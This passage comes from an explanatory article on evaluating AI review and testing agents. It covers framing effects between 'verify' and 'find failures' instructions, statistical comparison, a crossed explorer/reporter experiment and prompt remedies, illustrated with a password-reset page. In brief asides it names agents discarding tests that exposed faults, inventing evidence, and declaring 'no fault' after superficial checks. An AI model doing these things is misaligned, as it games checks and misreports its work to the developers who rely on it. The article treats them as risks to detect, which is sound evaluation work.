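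With 6 paraphrases and 3 repeats, each item has 18 verdicts per arm, but the 1,800 verdicts from 100 items aren't independent observations. McNemar's test needs one verdict per item in each arm, so the 18 must first be reduced to one, such as the majority verdict. A simpler alternative to the statistical model is to average the verdicts for each item, then resample whole items and whole paraphrases to get a confidence interval.

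Published guidance on error bars has also become more demanding. Miller recommends comparing results item by item and treating related questions as a cluster. On one reading test, clustering made the standard error more than three times as large as the usual calculation did. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends mixed-effects models, which also show how much of the variation comes from each source. NIST accepted comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that covers agents as well as models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to three or more conditions, as a study with a neutral arm requires.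 *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

Many published error bars still reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, and Messing advises treating them as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. None of the pairs remained separate after Messing allowed for variation between tasks and between the frameworks that run the models.

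### The crossed experiment

The protocol so far can show that an instruction changes the final verdicts of an agent with tools, but it can't show whether the agent examined different things or reported the same things differently. A crossed experiment separates these two effects by splitting the work between two agents. The first, the explorer, uses the site under a verify or a find-failures instruction. The second, the reporter, has no access to the site and writes a report from the explorer's log under one of the same two instructions. Every log goes to one reporter under each instruction, which makes four combinations.

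The following results are invented:

| | Reporter told to verify | Reporter told to find failures |
|---|---|---|
| Log from an explorer told to verify | Recall 40%, false positives 10% | Recall 50%, false positives 20% |
| Log from an explorer told to find failures | Recall 60%, false positives 10% | Recall 72%, false positives 22% |

Down each column, the reporter's instruction stays the same and the exploration changes. Recall rises by 20 or 22 points, while false positives rise by 0 or 2. Across each row, the log stays the same and the reporting changes. Recall and false positives both rise by 10 or 12 points. In this example, the find-failures instruction both improved the search and lowered the reporting threshold. An ordinary experiment would compare only the top left cell with the bottom right one, so it would show recall rising by 32 points and false positives by 12 without separating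 these two effects.

People who don't know the arm can also check whether each log contains evidence of each known fault. Ignoring lucky guesses,

recall = share of faults exposed in the log × share of exposed faults that the reporter flags

If the verify explorers expose 50% of the faults and the find-failures explorers expose 75%, a verify reporter that flags 80% of the exposed faults will flag 40% and 60% of all faults, as shown in the first column.

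The log should contain the explorer's actions and the site's responses, but not the explorer's instructions, comments or conclusions, because those would pass the framing on to the reporter. Even a file name such as `bug_hunt.py` could reveal it. The inputs will sometimes reveal it too, since a log full of impossible dates looks like a search for faults, but the experimenter can't remove them without removing the evidence. Each arm also needs many logs, because 50 reports on a single log would provide little evidence about exploration in general.

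Some of what the table attributes to the search is due to judgment, because an explorer has to interpret pages as it goes. If it sees nothing odd in a slow page, for example, it won't investigate further. Splitting the job between two agents may also change how they behave, so the experimenter should run some agents that do the whole job and check that their results resemble those in the cells where the two instructions match.

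No published study of verify and find-failures instructions appears to have used this design, but *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used the same technique of re-judging a fixed record. It repeated complete agent runs three times and, separately, had the judge model score one fixed set of recorded runs three times, to find out how much of the variation in scores came from the agents and how much from the judge. The standard deviations were small and similar, at 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points for the complete runs and 0.8 to 0.95 for the repeated judging. The instructions never changed, so the result isn't about framing.

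A third stage could isolate scoring by giving the same finished report to scorers with different instructions. Any consistent difference between their scores would come from how they convert findings into a number.

### What to record

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pages opened and inputs tried, in order | Whether the search changed, and when the agent stopped |
| Checks run, including failed and deleted ones | Whether the agent repaired or discarded a test that exposed a fault |
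| Findings, each with its evidence | Whether the agent found the real fault, and whether it left out something it saw |
| The stated probability of a fault for every item | Whether the agent's belief changed or only its threshold |
| The score and the rule behind it | Whether two scores measure the same thing |

The agent should give a probability for every item, including those it doesn't flag, because otherwise the experimenter can't apply a common cut-off to both arms. Ideally, it should give the probabilities before the score, so that the score can't anchor them.

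With full records, an experimenter can also find where two runs begin to differ. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) does this by aligning the recorded steps of repeated runs, using only the logs the system already produces. If verify and find-failures runs usually diverge at the choice of the first input, the difference in their reports is more likely to come from how the agent searched than from its threshold for reporting a problem. Repeated runs with the same instruction provide a baseline for how early runs diverge by chance.

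### What if the two instructions are different tasks?

If the two instructions are different tasks, as Shahriar and colleagues concede, comparing them might seem unfair, but this depends on the claim.

If the experimenter assigned the instructions at random and kept everything else equal, the wording caused the difference in what the agents reported, whether or not the two instructions mean the same thing. That may be all a team needs to know to choose a prompt for its reviewing agent.

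Comparing recall and false positive rates is also valid if every run ends with the same question about each item, such as "Does this feature meet its written requirements?" The correct answer to that question is the same whichever instruction the agent received.

A changed verdict isn't enough to show that the agent made a mistake, because the agent may reasonably take "find failures" to mean that misses are especially bad or that faults are common. The experimenter can test this by stating in every arm that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and that half of the items are faulty. The wording then gives the agent no good reason to use a different threshold. If the gap between arms closes, the agent was probably using the wording to fill in missing information. If the gap remains, it is much harder to defend. The crossed experiment provides another test, because two reporters with the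 same log and the same information about how common faults are should state the same probabilities, however they are told to use them.

To compare the forum tester's two instructions, "create tests" and "find bugs", an experimenter can convert their results into verdicts on the same items. This is necessary because a count of bugs can't be validly compared with a share of passing tests, nor can two scores that follow different rules. Under "create tests", a feature is flagged if any of its tests fail, and under "find bugs", it is flagged if the bug report lists a fault there. Testing both a faulty and a sound version of each feature would then give a recall and a false positive rate for each instruction that can be compared.

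## Which instructions make a report depend less on the wording?

A password-reset page lets people who have forgotten their password choose a new one through an emailed link. An agent told to verify such a page might give it 10/10, and an agent told to find its failures might return 20 suspicions. Five changes to the request could narrow that difference:

| Remedy | Sample instruction |
|---|---|
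| Ask a neutral question | "Determine whether the page meets its written requirements. 'No fault found' is an acceptable answer. List what you checked." |
| State the purpose and costs | "The page goes live on Friday and nobody else will check it. Missing a flaw that exposes accounts is 19 times as bad as a false alarm." |
| Separate finding from checking | First run: "List every way the page might break a requirement, with steps to reproduce it." Second run: "Follow these steps and record what happens. The claim may be wrong." |
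| Run both framings | First run: "Confirm that the page meets each requirement." Second run: "Find where the page fails each requirement." A person reviews the requirements on which they disagree. |
| Ask for evidence first | "For each requirement, record what you saw, where, and how it differs from the requirement. Then say how sure you are and what a person should check." |

Stating the purpose has the strongest experimental support, while the evidence-first report appears to have no measurements supporting it. All the support is indirect, because none of the studies below tested whether a remedy reduces the difference between what agents report under "verify" and "find failures" instructions.

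### A neutral question

A neutral question lets the agent report no problems without seeming to have failed. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its automated reviewer, suggests opening the summary with "no factual issues" when that is true. Slides from UT Austin give reviewers a category for cases where the requested goal or assumption is wrong.

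The closest measurement comes from Gloaguen and colleagues' bug-fixing agents. When told they could leave the code unchanged, the agents left already-repaired code alone more often, but they were no better at telling which code needed a change. A neutral question also doesn't specify how much evidence the agent needs. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, recall under the neutral prompt varied widely between models.

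An agent allowed to answer "no fault found" might do so after only loading the page and seeing nothing odd, so the sample instruction requires the agent to list what it checked.

### Purpose and costs

One paragraph explaining the purpose of runtime checks greatly reduced the failures that Codex's checks missed, but it helped three open models much less. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also recommends explaining the reasons for instructions in prompts generally. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can then apply the reason to cases that the rule didn't mention.

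Stating the costs gives the agent a reporting threshold that it would otherwise have to guess. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs these costs for its Codex reviewer. They count the time a person spends checking a finding, which the earlier cost threshold left out. A finding is worth reporting when

P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_fa > 0

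where C_saved is the harm that a correct finding prevents, C_check is the cost of checking it and C_fa is the further cost of a false alarm. Since P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct), this becomes

P(correct) > (C_check + C_fa) / (C_saved + C_fa)

Suppose a flaw on the reset page would expose accounts, with C_saved at 19 and C_fa at 1. If the term for checking is 0, the agent should report the flaw when its probability is above 1/20, or 0.05. If that term is 1, the threshold rises to 0.10. For a slightly misaligned button, with all three terms at 1, the threshold is 2/2, so even a certain finding isn't worth a separate report. Trębacz and colleagues similarly note that a correct comment about style can have negative value.

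One study found that an LLM code reviewer had higher precision when its guidelines limited it to serious problems it was sure about, and higher recall when they encouraged it to report freely. Letting the reviewer see the whole repository and run code helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. The study doesn't report testing whether a reviewer applies the right threshold when told how bad a missed issue is compared with a false alarm.

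How to weigh false alarms against missed mistakes also depends on what the review is for. OpenAI accepts somewhat lower recall in the reviewer it gives to developers, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the automated checks it uses to train code-writing models, it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. An agent told only to "review this code" can't tell which balance its user wants.

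An agent that is told the consequences of errors may weigh them too early and drop serious faults it hasn't investigated. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a secondary summary of Anthropic's guidance, warns against putting "find all issues" and "only report high-severity issues" in the same prompt. A model that follows wording more literally may then report fewer real faults. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, advises users of Claude Opus 4.8 to remove conservative language from review prompts and filter the findings afterwards.

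This is compatible with Anthropic's advice to flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements, because that advice limits the kind of finding, not its severity or certainty. A reset link that works twice breaks a requirement even if the agent can't yet tell how serious it is, so the agent would still report it. Under Anthropic's sample rules, the reviewer makes at most five comments on minor findings and gives a count of the rest, so the reader at least knows that some were left out.

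### Finding and checking in separate runs

If one run looks for possible faults and a second tests them, the first can report weak suspicions without all of them reaching a developer. Suppose software has 100 real faults and the first run reports 80 of them, along with 200 false alarms. Its precision is 80/280, or 29%. If the second run keeps 90% of the real faults and 20% of the false alarms, 72 real faults and 40 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 64%, while recall falls from 80% to 72%. The second run cannot raise recall unless it also looks for new faults.

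Anthropic's reviewer works this way, though its documentation includes no recall figure. Anthropic suggests requiring a file and line number for any claim about behaviour, so that a reviewer can't infer what a function does from its name. A stricter rule, such as PhotoStructure's "Only report verified bugs", suits the second run better, because in the first it could remove suspicions before anyone has tested them.

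*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. Separate agents tried to refute each candidate defect, at first seeing only the claim and not the argument for it. They rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The remaining candidates led to four entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, one of them still under embargo. The study reports no recall, and nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were real, so the 79% doesn't measure accuracy.

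Two of the cases show how the checking stage can fail. In one, ten dedicated reviewers unanimously endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, and a separate agent exposed the error by compiling the software and testing it. In the other, the reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw in the colour-management library lcms2, which was later revived and became a published vulnerability. Reviewers who only read and argue may share the finder's mistaken assumption, so the second run should try to reproduce the fault. It should also record what it rejects.

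A second reviewer can search the material again instead of checking the first reviewer's findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Pooling two reviews also keeps the false alarms from both.

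A second review by the same model may add little. Song cites his own earlier study, in which a second round raised false positives by 62% without improving recall. Neither study is strong evidence, since Song conducted both and couldn't confirm that all the same-model review records were unedited model output.

### Both framings, and what DeFrame adds

Running a verify instruction and a find-failures instruction separately shows the developer which conclusions change with the wording. But a disagreement only makes an item doubtful and doesn't show that it is faulty. In the earlier invented example with 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the two runs disagreed on 69 items, of which 36 (52%) were faulty, hardly more than the 50% in the whole set. Neither run flagged 14 of the faulty items, so these would never reach a person. Two runs of the same prompt would also disagree on some items by chance.

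In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested a related method for reducing social bias. The model first answers a question, then rewrites the question in the opposite framing. For example, "men are more rational than women" might become "women are more emotional than men". The model then uses both versions to write a guideline for a fair and consistent answer, and revises its first answer to follow it.

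The main results cover eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the method reduced the average gap between framings by 92% and the bias score by 93%. Ordinary instructions to be fair often reduced average bias but left much of the gap between framings.

The improvement was less consistent in detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap in bias scores fell from 12.3 points to 0.2 on BBQ questions about disability, but only from 3.9 to 2.5 on questions about gender. In a test with open-ended answers, the gap in harmful responses fell from 3.1 percentage points to 1.7.

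These figures are a poor guide to software review. The BBQ questions left out the information needed to choose between two people, so "Unknown" was always the right answer, and a model could close the gap by becoming more cautious. A code reviewer that always answered "no fault" would also give the same verdict under both framings, but it would miss every fault. The two framings of each BBQ question were also meant to be equivalent, whereas "verify" and "find failures" can reasonably lead an agent to do different work.

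DeFrame can't make up for a poor search either, because rewriting an answer doesn't show what happens when somebody uses a reset link twice. It does give some reason to try asking an agent to consider the opposite instruction before it reaches a verdict. The full method takes four model calls per question. Two separate runs take only two if each is a single call, and they keep the first verdict from influencing the second, but a person then has to settle any disagreements.

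### Evidence before a verdict

A reply in *Are you noticing AI bias in test creation versus finding bugs goals?*, the forum thread about scores of 10 and 0, proposed the evidence-first report. It would give the observed behaviour, where it happened, what changed from a baseline, the tool's confidence level and what a person should review next. The reply gave the example of a user flow that still passes although the data exchanged behind the page has changed, which may not be a bug but is worth checking.

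The same person was building a tool that records this data, ignores expected differences such as timestamps, and compares versions of the software. An ordinary program can make that comparison, so telling the agent to be suspicious or reassuring won't affect it. The instruction can still affect which flows the agent runs through the tool. The baseline can also be wrong. If both versions of a checkout apply the same discount twice, the comparison won't show the error.

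Linking each finding to a written rule makes invented requirements easier to spot. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes an OpenAI feature that points developers to the guidance behind a finding. Specific rules also leave less for the agent to guess. OpenAI's sample rule "Verify that authentication middleware wraps every route" specifies what to look for, even though it begins with "verify".

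Asking for evidence can lead an agent to report problems that don't exist. In Jin and Chen's experiment, models rejected more correct code when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. A field for "what a person should check" could similarly encourage an agent to find something to enter, so the form should allow "nothing". Anthropic recommends asking for test output, the command and its result, or a screenshot. The agent may invent this evidence, so a log saved directly by the tool is safer than the agent's own copy.

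### The password-reset page

Suppose the password-reset page has six written requirements. An agent told to verify the page creates ten tests, all of ordinary resets, and reports that all ten passed. An agent told to look for failures lists 20 suspected problems, including a reset link that works twice, a dull button colour and the lack of a text-message option. The first report misses the reusable link, while the second includes it but gives the developer no reason to check it before the button colour.

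To combine the remedies, the developer starts two runs, one told to confirm each requirement and the other to find where the page fails it. Both receive the same statement of purpose and costs, end with the same neutral question and may answer "no fault found". A third run receives the suspected faults without the arguments for them and tries to reproduce each one. The report then looks like this, with invented results:

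| Requirement | What the agents did and saw | Result | For a person to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page emails a reset link | Requested a link, which arrived | No fault found | Nothing |
| The link expires after 30 minutes | Didn't test this, because the runs ended after 10 minutes | Unknown | Try a link after 31 minutes |
| The link works only once | Used one link to change the password twice, in 3 of 3 attempts | Fault, probability 0.97 | Fix before release |
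| The page doesn't reveal who has an account | Saw the same message each time, but after 0.9 seconds for real accounts and 0.2 for others | Runs disagree, probability of a fault 0.4 | Repeat the timing test |
| A new password has at least 12 characters | Tried 11, which the page rejected, and 12, which it accepted | No fault found | Nothing |
| People can use the page without a mouse | Completed a reset with the keyboard alone | No fault found | Nothing |

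The report has no overall score, because an average would hide the reusable link and the untested expiry time. The button colour and the text-message option don't appear in the table because they break no requirement. The developer can still find them in a separate list of rejected suspicions, which matters if the written requirements left something out.

This report still depends on what the first two runs try. If neither had tried a link twice, the third would have had nothing to reproduce. Three runs also cost more than a single review, and Anthropic puts the average price of its own multi-agent review at $15–25. That expense is easy to justify for a page that protects people's accounts, but for a help page, one run with a neutral question, stated costs and an evidence form is probably enough.
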